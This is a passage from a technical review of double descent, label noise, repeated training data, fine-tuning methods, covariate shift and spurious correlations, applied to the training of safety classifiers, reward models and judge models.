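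In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) study a network's final layer separately from the earlier layers, which turn an image into features. At each stage of training, they fit a new linear classifier to the features and compare it with the network's own final layer. If the new classifier does much better, the final layer is using the features poorly. In their example of double descent during training, the features themselves got worse for a time, and the final layer was also badly matched to them. The peak disappeared when they removed the label noise. They attribute the peak to a non-standard way of training, but noisy labels are normal for reward models and safety classifiers.

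In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three plain networks without convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise, and tracked the correctly and wrongly labelled images separately. The largest network, which has six hidden layers, learned only the correct labels for the first 100 epochs. It then memorised the wrong ones until about epoch 7,000, and its test loss rose. After that the test loss fell, although the network continued to fit the wrong labels.

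The two smaller networks trained for a million epochs without a second descent, even though they fitted the wrong labels about as well as the largest network did. The smallest has about 3.7 million parameters, or 74 per training image, and the middle one has 184 per image. Having many parameters per label and fitting every label were therefore not enough to produce a second descent. The largest network has 288 parameters per image, but it is also deeper, so the experiment doesn't show whether size or depth caused its second descent.

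Kubo and colleagues propose that the large network learns to process wrongly labelled images along a separate internal path, so the rest of the network can still predict well. In its deeper layers, the average activations for correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class moved further apart as it memorised the wrong labels. One neuron also developed very large activations at about the time of the second descent. The evidence is mixed, because the middle network separated the two groups just as clearly without a second descent, and similar neurons eventually appeared in all three networks.

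The two explanations agree that networks learn correct labels first and wrong ones later, but they differ on why the error falls in the last phase. Stephenson and Lee think the network learns useful features that it had missed. Kubo and colleagues attribute the fall to a reorganisation that limits the harm from the wrong labels. Only the first explanation has support from experiments that removed the supposed cause.

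### How wrong labels affect nearby inputs

When benign overfitting occurs in linear regression, the fitted curve has a narrow spike at each wrong label and stays close to the truth everywhere else. Gamba and colleagues tested whether deep networks behave this way. They made a series of copies of each training image, altering each copy slightly more than the last, and recorded the network's prediction for every copy.

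Networks near the interpolation threshold fitted wrong labels so sharply that a small change to the image could undo the fit. Larger networks confidently predicted the wrong label for the image and for a wide range of altered copies. They also confidently predicted the correct label around correctly labelled images, which are the large majority, and Gamba and colleagues believe that this is why the larger networks' average test error falls.

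This explanation predicts that a larger model will not help where wrong labels are concentrated. The researchers tested this by corrupting 80% of the labels in 20 randomly chosen classes of CIFAR-100. They used asymmetric noise, in which the wrong labels follow a pattern instead of being spread evenly. Test error still showed double descent on the 80 untouched classes, but the second descent disappeared on the corrupted ones.

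In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023) took each mislabelled image and checked the class of the correctly labelled images whose features were most similar to its own. In wide five-layer convolutional networks, about 60% of mislabelled images were surrounded by images of their true class, which would help the network to treat the wrong label as an isolated exception. In ResNet-18s past the threshold, none were, because the network had grouped every mislabelled image with the class of its wrong label. The ResNets still had a second descent, so isolating the mistakes can't be the whole explanation for it. But with label noise, the wide five-layer networks were about 5 percentage points more accurate on the test set than the ResNets.

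Wrong labels in a judge's training data are often concentrated too, because annotators share blind spots and follow the same instructions. Suppose the annotators for a safety classifier usually marked harmful requests as safe when they were written as fiction. If the classifier behaves like the networks of Gamba and colleagues, a larger one will repeat this mistake more confidently and over a wider range of wordings. Its average error may still fall, since most requests aren't fiction. Gamba and colleagues warn of severe effects when the training data are unbalanced or the mix of inputs changes. If fiction made up 2% of the training prompts and then 30% of the prompts in use, the overall error could rise sharply without any change in the classifier. To detect the problem, a developer would need error rates for each kind of content, measured against labels from more careful annotators.

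### Noisy validation labels

Validation labels usually contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels. Random mistakes do not hide a peak in the error rate. With ten classes and 20% noise, the error measured against noisy labels is 20% plus 0.78 times the true error. This makes the curve higher and flatter, but it still rises and falls at the same points.

Systematic mistakes are more serious because a classifier that repeats them is marked correct. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, a study of ten widely used data sets, gives an example from CIFAR-10. When the researchers scored networks against corrected labels, the 11-layer VGG-11 overtook the 19-layer VGG-19 if the share of originally mislabelled images in the test set rose by just 5%.

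For *Double Descent Optimization Pattern and Aliasing*, Dubost, Hong and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to distinguish aeroplanes from ships, using 300 training images and 300 validation images, with wrong labels in either set, both or neither. A second descent appeared during training only when both sets had wrong labels. When only the training set had them, the curve at most plateaued.

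This can't be true in general, because Nakkiran and colleagues measured most of their peaks against clean test labels, as did Kubo and colleagues. Part of the difference may be that Dubost and colleagues measured loss, which depends on confidence, instead of the error rate. A classifier that gives the true class a probability of 99% has a loss of 0.01 on a correctly labelled image and 4.6 on a mislabelled one, so validation loss can rise just because the classifier has become more confident in correct answers. In most of their experiments, Rath-Manakidis and colleagues found a second descent during training in the error rate but none in the loss, which stayed high after its first minimum, so a developer who monitors only the loss could miss the second descent.

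The learning rate also affects whether a developer sees the second descent. Dubost and colleagues saw it when the learning rate was low. At higher rates, the rise and fall could happen so quickly that measurements once per epoch missed them. They also found the pattern without artificial noise, in networks that forecast epileptic seizures from brain recordings, for six of nine patients. For one of the other three, the loss fell smoothly, and for two it rose and did not come back down.

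### Peaks without added noise

Some networks have a peak in test error even without corrupted labels. Nakkiran and colleagues found this with both kinds of image network on CIFAR-100 and with the translation models. They also found it on CIFAR-10 when they trained ResNets to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to the images and measured the error on images altered in this way.

Results on CIFAR-10 conflict when no label noise is added. Gu and colleagues found a peak for five-layer networks, while Nakkiran and colleagues found none for a similar design. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues saw no second descent during training in the two designs they tried. On 4,000 images of handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found a peak only after adding label noise. Belkin and colleagues had reported one without it for a similar network and the same number of digits, but they trained with squared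 error, unlike Gu and colleagues.

One explanation is that these data sets already contained wrong labels. Stephenson and Lee avoided CIFAR-100 because it is known to have many more wrong or ambiguous labels than CIFAR-10. Gu and colleagues likewise suggest that they saw a peak with CIFAR-10 but not with the digits because CIFAR-10 has more wrong labels.

Nakkiran and colleagues doubt that noise is the fundamental cause of the peak in error, and attribute it instead to misspecification, which also acts like noise in linear regression. In their example, the wrong labels come from a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn. Someone who knew the rule could predict every label, so strictly speaking the data would contain no noise. The network would still have to memorise those labels one by one, and its error would have the same peak. They therefore see random labels as just a convenient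 way to make the data hard for the network to fit.

On this view, a judge may have a peak in test error even when its training data is carefully labelled, because a content policy may draw distinctions that annotators apply consistently but the model can't learn from the text it sees.

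## Language models with scarce data, and pretrained networks

Most of the networks described so far started from random weights and trained on the same images hundreds or thousands of times. A reward model or safety classifier usually starts from a trained language model, and its developer often tunes it for only an epoch or two. Two kinds of experiment come closer to this: training language models on so little text that the text has to be repeated, and fitting pretrained networks to small datasets with wrong labels.

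### Repeating a small part of the text

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained language models on 100 billion tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% came from a small subset of the text, repeated many times. The researchers kept the share of repeated tokens fixed and varied the size of the subset, from 1% of the training tokens repeated 10 times to 0.01% repeated 1,000 times. They measured loss on held-out text that contained none of the repeated data.

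Hernandez and colleagues found that repeating part of the training data did the most harm at an intermediate number of repeats, and little harm when the repeats were few or very many. When 0.1% of the data appeared about 100 times, the test loss of a model with 800 million parameters rose nearly to that of a model with 340 million. They call this a fall in effective model size, which is the size of a model that would have the same loss if trained without the repetition.

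The harmful range depended on model size. When the subset appeared 1,220 times, models with 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 55% of their size, while a model with a billion parameters performed like one 80% of its size. With 122 repeats, the damage was greatest at around a billion parameters. Increasing model size could therefore reduce the damage or worsen it, depending on how often the subset was repeated.

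The damage peaked as the model's loss on the repeated text approached zero, which is the interpolation threshold for that subset alone. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model uses some of its capacity to memorise this text. They estimate that an 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token on ordinary text and a 400-million-parameter model about 2.2, while memorised text has a loss of zero. If the larger model spent half its capacity on memorising the repeated tenth of the data, its average training loss would be 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98. This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorisation even though it makes predictions on new text worse. The damage is smaller with few repeats because there is too much text to memorise, and with very many repeats because the subset is so small that memorising it takes little capacity.

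A full double descent curve appeared during training only when 90% of the tokens were repeats. At 50%, the rise and fall flattened into a long plateau.

Average test loss understated some of the harm. With 3% repeated data, effective model size fell by at most 15% when measured by test loss, but by as much as a factor of three when measured by a test of copying a paragraph. The harm also persisted after fine-tuning. Models pretrained at the most damaging number of repeats and then fine-tuned on unique computer code did worse than models trained on the code from scratch, as if they had 1.6 times fewer parameters. A judge built on a language model damaged this way might inherit some of the harm.

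A judge's developer could also create such data by repeating a few hundred carefully checked examples within a much larger set to give them more weight. Hernandez and colleagues did not train classifiers, so their repeat counts may not apply. Their warning sign is easier to transfer. A developer can track the training loss on the repeated examples and expect the most harm as it nears zero.

### Repeating all of the text

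Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, repeated the whole data set instead of a part of it. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Training for up to four epochs worked almost as well as training on new data. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs ended with only 0.5% higher validation loss than one trained on the same total number of tokens without repetition. Returns from repetition diminished sharply after about 16 epochs.

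Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated that repeating data just twice could noticeably harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters, though they expected longer training to soften the effect. The two results don't strictly conflict, because Muennighoff and colleagues trained much smaller models and repeated all their data equally.

In an appendix, Muennighoff and colleagues report training several models on 100 million tokens for different numbers of epochs, some of them much larger. Every model's loss rose at 200 epochs and fell again with more. Each point on these curves comes from a separate training run with its own schedule, so the curves compare finished models rather than following one model through training. Despite the later fall, 59 epochs gave the lowest loss for models with 146 million parameters trained on the same amount of text. The researchers removed most of the runs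 with a rise and fall before fitting their formula for the value of repeated data, because the formula assumes that more epochs never increase the loss.

A sentence can usually continue in several ways, but the training text contains only one of them. A model that memorises that continuation is fitting something much like label noise, even though nobody had added wrong labels to this text. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) gives some support to this reading. When existing language models were trained further on limited text from one field, the loss on the tokens that were hardest to predict fell and then rose markedly.

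Recent studies agree on the rise in loss and seldom find the second fall:

- In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), two models trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text reached their lowest validation loss, about 4.9, at around five epochs. By 32 epochs it was above 7.6.
- *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) puts the minimum at roughly 9 to 14 epochs for one model size, and earlier for larger models.
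- *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) covers models that generate text by gradually filling in missing words. For a fixed amount of data, loss first fell and then rose with model size, and double descent appeared in a minority of runs.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) gives a formula for when the rise begins. The best number of epochs is about 4.5 times the square root of the number of unique tokens per parameter. A model with 511 million parameters and a billion tokens did best at 5.8 epochs, whereas three much smaller models showed no rise even after 64 epochs.

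By this formula, the best number of epochs drops to one when a model has about 20 parameters per token. Llama Guard had half a million parameters per training example, so its examples would have to average 25,000 tokens to reach that ratio. The formula describes models that learn from scratch to predict every token, and it may not hold for a pretrained network that learns one label per example. Still, it is consistent with the overfitting that OpenAI's researchers saw in their reward model after a single epoch.

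These results don't rule out a much later second descent, since the runs with a reported length stopped at 32 or 64 epochs, and Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss start to fall again only after 200. A descent that late is of little use for a judge trained for one or two epochs.

### Stronger weight decay

Muennighoff and colleagues suspected that too many parameters hurt only because their models had too little regularisation. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, using just 200 million tokens of web text but setting no limit on compute. With the usual settings, too many epochs or too many parameters raised the loss. Even with the best number of epochs for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

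They then tuned the weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and works much like the ridge penalty in linear regression. The standard value is 0.1. The best values were 8 to 32 times higher:

| Parameters | Best number of epochs | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

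With these settings, the loss fell at every increase in size. A curve fitted to the four models levels off at a loss of 3.43 for unlimited size, compared with 3.75 for the best model with standard weight decay. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 2.29 times as much text to reach 3.43, and 2.09 times as much to match the largest model they trained. The steady fall in loss matches the result of Nakkiran and colleagues for linear regression, where using the best penalty at each size removes the peak.

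Averaging the predictions of several models helped even more. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the 3.43 projected for a single model of unlimited size. One small model trained on text generated by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the improvement.

In the experiment closest to tuning a judge, Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained language model from Meta, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. This time stronger weight decay did not help, possibly because it pulls weights towards zero and away from their useful pretrained values. Averaging still helped, raising the mean score on three mathematics tests from 35.8% with one model to 40.6% with eight. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that the large weight decay values in the table would protect a pretrained judge.

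Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, turned the cost of repetition into a formula. They trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters for up to 16 epochs and found that a simple extra term describes the damage fairly well:

extra loss = P × R × N/U

R is the number of epochs after the first, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. P measures how easily a given training method overfits. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%.

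Strong weight decay provides this protection, but it raises the loss when a model sees its data only once. It helps only when data are scarce relative to the computing used to train on them. At one fixed amount of computing, strong weight decay lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3 with 250 million unique tokens, but raised it slightly, from 18.5 to 18.8, with 500 million.

Lovelace and colleagues found that, past a certain budget, enlarging the model works better than repeating the data more. With 500 million tokens, a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three epochs reached a perplexity of 17.7, while a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten epochs reached 20.4. Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to a baseline formula that fitted the earlier data poorly, and say that the two analyses agree once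 the formula is corrected.

The extra term in their formula can only grow with the number of epochs, so it cannot produce a second descent. They acknowledge this and warn that the formula may fail beyond 16 epochs.

### Fine-tuning pretrained image networks

In *Frozen Overparameterization*, Dar, Luzi and Baraniuk (2022) looked for double descent in transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task is adapted to another. They trained three kinds of image network on a large collection of photographs with no added label noise. They then trained each network on a smaller set from a different collection, such as CIFAR-10, usually with 20% of the labels wrong. This second stage lasted 8,000 epochs at a low learning rate to give any peak time to appear.

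When the pretrained ResNet-18 was trained on new data, its test error rose and fell again only if the new dataset was large enough and had wrong labels. On small datasets, a network that started from random weights could show this peak when the pretrained one did not, so the pretrained weights must have suppressed it. Dar and colleagues conclude that pretraining regularises the network, more strongly when new data are scarce. More pretraining data also made ResNet-18 slower to fit the new labels and sometimes lowered the peak. The other two designs, DenseNet and a vision transformer, sometimes had a peak even with clean labels.

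Without a peak, the error depends less on exactly when training stops, but it can still be high. It is also hard to say whether a judge's error would peak. In the vision transformer experiments, 4,000 images counted as a fairly large set. Most judges have more labels than that, but their networks are also hundreds of times larger than those vision transformers.

Dar and colleagues then froze some of the pretrained layers, leaving those weights unchanged in the second stage. When they froze every layer of ResNet-18 except the last, the network could not fit the noisy labels, and the peak during training disappeared even with a large set.

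The vision transformer has six main blocks, which let them vary the number of frozen layers in finer steps. With only the last layer free to change, the network did not fit its training data, and its test error was fairly good. When they also unfroze one block, the network reached the interpolation threshold and its error peaked. As they unfroze more, the error fell again. How far it fell depended on the amount of data:

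- With 640 images, a network with several free blocks did as well as one with only a free last layer, or better, although freeing every layer was not always best.
- With 4,000 images, the error never came back down to the level of the network with only a free last layer.

Developers face the same choice with judges. Some train only a last layer on top of a frozen language model, as a linear probe does, while others train a few added weights or retrain the whole network. If judges behave like these image networks, training only the last layer would be fairly safe with noisy labels, and unfreezing slightly more could be the worst option. This is an inference from small networks that classify tiny photographs into ten or more classes, and the peak would certainly be in a different place in a large language model.

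### Training a few added weights

More direct evidence comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to tune large models with less memory and compute. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights, adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix, and trains only the thin matrices. Their width, called the rank, sets how much the network can change.

In *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, Ma (2026) varied the LoRA rank and compared each result with full training of the same layers. The main experiment used DeiT-Tiny, a small pretrained vision transformer, and 5,000 images from CIFAR-100 with 20% of the labels wrong.

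| Rank | Trained weights, relative to full training | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 1.57 |
| 64 | 0.44 | 2.10 |
| 128 | 0.89 | 2.09 |
| 192 | 1.33 | 2.07 |
| 768 | 5.33 | 1.95 |
| Full training of the same layers | 1 | 1.98 |

The smallest possible adapter, with a rank of one, did best and also beat training the last layer alone. The loss rose steeply once the adapter could fit the wrong labels, at a rank of about 24, and peaked at rank 64. It then fell so slowly that LoRA matched full training only once it had several times as many trainable weights. The loss stayed above its rank-one value at every higher rank tested.

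Counting parameters would not have located the threshold, because the last layer alone has 19,300 weights for 5,000 images and still could not fit the labels. When Ma trained ResNet-18 from random weights on the same images, the loss after the peak fell well below its earlier minimum, so the data did not prevent a second descent.

Labels from human annotators, with their natural errors, produced an even larger rise than random wrong labels. Increasing training from 40 to 80 epochs moved the peak from rank 64 to rank 32, so an adapter that is below the threshold after a short run may reach it in a longer one.

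Ma also tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to classify 5,000 news items by topic, again with 20% wrong labels. This task is close to a safety classifier's. The loss rose and then fell as the rank increased, and this time the second minimum was slightly lower than the first. Compared with full training of the same layers, the loss was 0.061 higher at rank one and 0.058 higher at rank 448, so training hundreds of times as many weights lowered the loss by only 0.003. Full training had the lowest loss, so the smallest adapter isn't always best.

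Tuning with clean validation labels removed most of the rise. When Ma used these labels to choose the learning rate, weight decay and stopping point for DeiT-Tiny, the gap between the best and worst ranks fell from 0.53 to 0.16. Every selected model had stopped training before it fitted its training labels, so tuning had kept all the adapters short of the threshold.

### Whether double descent matters in practice

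Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent hardly ever appears in real applications. They give three reasons. First, the curve depends on measuring complexity by parameter count, an objection they and Curth had raised earlier. Second, the peak should vanish with suitable regularisation, and practitioners nearly always use some, if only early stopping. Third, large studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally show no such curve.

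The experiments above support the second reason. Kim and colleagues removed the harm from extra parameters by tuning weight decay, and Ma's tuned adapters never reached the threshold. Dar and colleagues found that pretraining alone removed the peak on small datasets.

The third reason is weaker where data are scarce. The best-known formula from those studies of model size assumes that the model sees every token only once, so those studies provide little evidence about training repeatedly on a small set. Muennighoff and colleagues did train this way and found the peak, then left most of those runs out of their own formula. Hernandez and colleagues found severe damage when only a tenth of the training tokens were repeats, and web text contains many accidental duplicates. Some of the rise in loss also remained after Ma's tuning. A full double descent curve is rare in practice, but the rise in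 loss that forms its first half is common when data are scarce.

Jeffares and van der Schaar advise against treating the peak as a practical problem that needs its own solution, but they don't discuss a consequence of their argument for judges. The claim that a judge's size protects it from noisy labels relies on the second descent, which a judge never reaches if its training stops before the threshold. Such a judge may still be accurate because of early stopping and what the network learned in pretraining, but these reasons for confidence are separate from the second descent, and a developer would have to check them on the judge itself.

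Jeffares and van der Schaar value research on double descent as a test for broader theories. They also say it has contributed to the study of underspecification, where many different networks fit the same data equally well.

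## What happens when the inputs change

A low error on held-out data may not carry over to new kinds of input. Theorists have mostly studied this problem under covariate shift, where the right answer for each input stays the same. A safety classifier faces covariate shift when its users start writing in another language. If the content policy changes, the right answers change too, and none of the theory below applies.

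### Where growth lowers both errors

The simplest case is linear regression with fewer features than examples. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, show that a shift in the inputs multiplies the error by a single number. That number is the ratio of the new inputs' variance to the training inputs' variance in each direction, averaged over all directions.

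Suppose half of the directions have a variance of 1.8 in training and the other half 0.2. If the two halves swap, the total variance stays the same, but the error becomes (0.2/1.8 + 1.8/0.2)/2 = 4.6 times as large. The model learned the low-variance directions poorly because the training inputs hardly varied along them, and the new inputs vary most along those directions. A shift can also reduce the error. If the variance instead fell from 0.2 to 0 in one half and rose from 1.8 to 2 in the other, the error would fall by 44%.

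Tripuraneni and colleagues then analyse random-feature regression, which uses a network with a random, fixed first layer like the one Belkin and colleagues trained on digits. The error on shifted inputs shows double descent too, with a peak at the interpolation threshold. Past the threshold, if there is no penalty on large weights, the two errors lie on a straight line as the network grows:

error on shifted inputs = a + b × error on held-out inputs

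The constants a and b depend on the shift but not on the size of the network, and b is never negative. Enlarging the network therefore cannot reduce one error while increasing the other. When a shift moves variance towards directions that had little variance in training, b is at least 1, so the error on shifted inputs falls at least as fast as the held-out error and the gap between them narrows.

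Real image classifiers follow a similar pattern. Recht and colleagues, cited by Tripuraneni and colleagues, found that each percentage point of accuracy gained on CIFAR-10's original test set tended to bring a gain of 1.7 points on a newly collected test set.

The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The rule that gives the right answer is the same before and after the shift.
- The inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero, both before and after. For the simplest version of the results, their overall variance also stays the same.
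- The right answer is a weighted sum of the input features, and the true weights have no preferred direction.
- The numbers of input features, examples and random features all grow without limit, in fixed proportions.

The linear relation between the two errors also holds only past the threshold. Below it, Tripuraneni and colleagues found that the relation was far from linear. A reward model trained for only one epoch may be below the threshold, in which case the result does not apply to it.

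Tuning a ridge penalty on data from the training source can bring back a peak in the error on shifted inputs. In simulations with noisy labels, Tripuraneni and colleagues chose the best penalty for each network size. When they chose it using shifted inputs, the error on those inputs never rose with size. When they chose it using inputs from the training source, which are all that most developers have, the error on strongly shifted inputs still rose and then fell as size increased, though the peak was no longer at the threshold. The two penalties converged as the network became very large.

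### Shifts that help and shifts that harm

Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, ask which shifts harm a linear model that fits every noisy label. They start from data that allow benign overfitting, with k strong directions that carry the signal and N weak ones that absorb the noise. With n examples and a noise variance of σ², noise adds about σ²(k/n + n/N) to the held-out error, as in the earlier calculation. If a shift multiplies the variance of the strong directions by α and that of the weak ones by β, this becomes, up to constant factors:

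error due to noise after the shift = σ²(αk/n + βn/N)

With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and a noise variance of 1, the formula gives these errors:

| Weak directions | No shift | Strong variance doubled, weak cut to a tenth | Strong variance halved, weak doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.060 | 0.025 | 0.105 |
| 100,000 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.007 |

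The same shift in inputs can help a model near the peak and harm one far from it. Near the peak, the model spreads the noise over relatively few weak directions, so each holds a lot of it, and the error depends mainly on how much new inputs vary along them. With a million weak directions, each holds so little noise that the error depends only on the strong directions, and the model behaves like an ordinary regression on ten features.

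Adding weak directions lowers the error in both shifted columns but does not change the term αk/n. Mallinar and colleagues conclude that more overparameterisation protects a model against shifts in the weak directions but not in the strong ones.

Researchers tested the prediction by fitting linear models to two classes of CIFAR-10 images. Blurring the test images reduces their variance, and the models were more accurate on the blurred images than on the originals. Adding pixel noise increases the variance in weak directions, and it lowered accuracy. Applying both blur and noise helped models far from the peak and harmed those near it.

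Neural networks followed the theory only if they had more input features than training examples. With fewer, both kinds of shift increased the error, however wide the network was. ResNets trained on the full CIFAR-10 set behaved the same way. The theory depends on the number of input features per example, so it doesn't necessarily apply to a guard model with half a million parameters per label.

### When overfitting stays benign

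The formula of Mallinar and colleagues assumes that the training and new inputs vary along the same set of directions. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, drop this assumption and allow the new inputs to vary in any way. They prove that a linear model that overfits benignly on held-out data also does so on shifted data, with an error that shrinks at the same rate as examples are added, if three conditions hold:

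- The signal lies almost entirely in the strong directions.
- The variance along those directions has grown by no more than a constant factor.
- The total variance of the new inputs in the weak directions is similar to what it was in training, or smaller.

How the new inputs spread their variance among the weak directions doesn't matter.

If the last condition fails, the noise stored in the weak directions affects predictions. Tang and colleagues construct a case in which the new inputs vary as much in the weak directions as in the strong ones. The error of ridge regression with any penalty then shrinks no faster than 1/√n, compared with 1/n when the new inputs vary little in the weak directions. With 10,000 examples, those rates correspond to errors of 0.01 and 0.0001, up to constants. Principal component regression keeps the faster rate because it fits a model only to the strongest directions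 in the training inputs, so it has no weights in the weak ones. This works only because the signal is in the strong directions.

*On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) allows larger shifts in the strong directions. It studies random-feature networks, adding a random shift to each input while keeping the true function unchanged. As the number of examples grows, the excess error on held-out inputs goes to zero, but on shifted inputs it stays above a constant proportional to the label noise and the size of the shift. A judge could therefore look nearly perfect on held-out data and still have substantial error on shifted inputs.

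Wider networks reduce this remaining error. One part of it is proportional to the ratio of input features to random features, so doubling the width (the number of random features) halves it. The rest does not depend on width. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks also reduces the error, but by less as the networks get wider.

Hao and colleagues assume that the shift is independent of the input. This is reasonable for a new group of users but not for an attacker who rewrites a prompt until the classifier passes it. They cite earlier work by Hao and Zhang, who proved that under such deliberate changes, a benignly overfitted model's error can grow without limit as training examples are added.

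### Waterbirds and blond men

In all of these theories, making a model larger past the threshold helps or at least does no harm. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found a case in which larger models had lower average error but much higher error on one kind of input.

The experiments used two image data sets, each with a spurious correlation. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities, the task is to tell whether a person is blond, and few of the blond people are men. The label and the spurious feature (background in Waterbirds, gender in CelebA) divide each data set into four groups. The smallest groups, waterbirds on land and blond men, each make up about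 1% of the training images.

Sagawa and colleagues measured the error in each group and reported the highest, called the worst-group error. If the proportions of the groups change but the kinds of images within each group stay the same, the average error cannot exceed this figure.

For CelebA they trained ResNets of width 1 to 96. For Waterbirds they passed each image through a fixed, pretrained network and trained a classifier on 1 to 10,000 random features of the result. They also reweighted the training loss so that all four groups counted equally, which requires knowing the group of every training image. A third experiment used artificial data.

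| Data | Worst-group error of the best small model | Worst-group error of models that fit every training label |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Artificial data | 28.5% | about 55% |

The best small models did not fit all of their training data. On CelebA, the best was the smallest network, with a training error of 12.4% on its worst group. As the networks grew, average test error fell, as the double descent curve predicts, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen a large network.

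### Why a large model memorises the minority

The large models fitted every training image of a blond man but got most new ones wrong. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorising, meaning that the model fits an example using details peculiar to it, which don't help with other examples.

Sagawa and colleagues propose that when a model can fit every training example, training favours the solution that requires memorising the fewest. In their artificial dataset of 3,000 examples, the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, so a model that relies on it has to memorise the 300 exceptions. The core feature determines the label but is so noisy that even the best classifier using it alone would get about 16% of the examples wrong, so a model that relies on it has to memorise about 480. On their account, training should therefore favour the spurious feature.

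If the spurious feature agreed with the label only half of the time, a model relying on it would have to memorise 1,500 examples, and it would have fewer to memorise if it relied on the core feature. In the experiments, the harm from size disappeared when the groups were balanced or when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise. In both cases, an overparameterised model had the lowest worst-group error.

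Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier with many noise features. With enough noise features, each training example has its own nearly separate direction, so the model can correct its prediction for one example with almost no effect on the others. Each correction adds to the total size of the weights. The squared size of the weights grows with the number of minority examples if the model uses the spurious feature, and with the number of all examples if it uses the core feature. Training finds the smallest weights that fit the data, so the model uses the spurious feature when the minority is tiny. In their theorem, the minority is at most one example in 2,001, and the worst-group error is at least two thirds for a large enough model but less than a quarter for a small one.

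Belkin and colleagues used the same preference for small weights to explain why average error falls after the peak. Here that preference lowers average error by leading the model to rely on the wrong feature.

Small models avoid this problem because they cannot memorise the training examples, so they can lower the reweighted loss only by finding a pattern that works for all four groups. Once a model can fit every example, reweighting has little effect, and for the linear classifier it does not change the final solution.

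Sagawa and colleagues got better results by cutting every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA images. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, slightly below the small model's 11.3%. With balanced groups, increasing the model's size lowered both errors. The Qwen team's paired requests about bombs and cakes follow the same principle. Both methods require the developer to know about the spurious feature beforehand.

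### Larger pretrained models

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied the case where the developer doesn't know the groups and minimises the average training loss. They varied the width and depth of several image networks and of BERT, an early pretrained language model, and trained them until they fitted all or nearly all of their training data. Larger networks never did clearly worse on the worst group. Larger pretrained networks did better on it in Waterbirds and in MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, in which words such as "not" are the spurious feature. Size made little difference on CelebA. Networks that started from random weights neither improved nor got worse with size.

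This doesn't refute Sagawa and colleagues, who also found high worst-group error at every model size without reweighting. Their large models lost the benefit of reweighting, which Pham and colleagues didn't use. Pham and colleagues' new finding is that increasing model size can help when the model is pretrained, perhaps because a pretrained network already has good features for recognising the bird and relies less on the background. They did not test this explanation, and they still recommend methods that use group labels when these are available.

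LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, without early stopping. They balanced the classes, such as blond and not blond, which doesn't require knowing the groups within each class. When the balancing method was suitable, larger models were generally more accurate on the worst group. When the method was unsuitable or the classes were not balanced, larger models were no more accurate on the worst group, or were less accurate.

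One of the four data sets LaBonte and colleagues used, CivilComments, is close to a safety classifier's task because models label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious feature is the mention of a group such as women, Muslims or gay people, which is more common in toxic comments. Accuracy on the worst group fell slightly once BERT was large enough to fit every label, whereas on Waterbirds and CelebA it kept improving as models grew well past that point. The researchers have no explanation for the difference.

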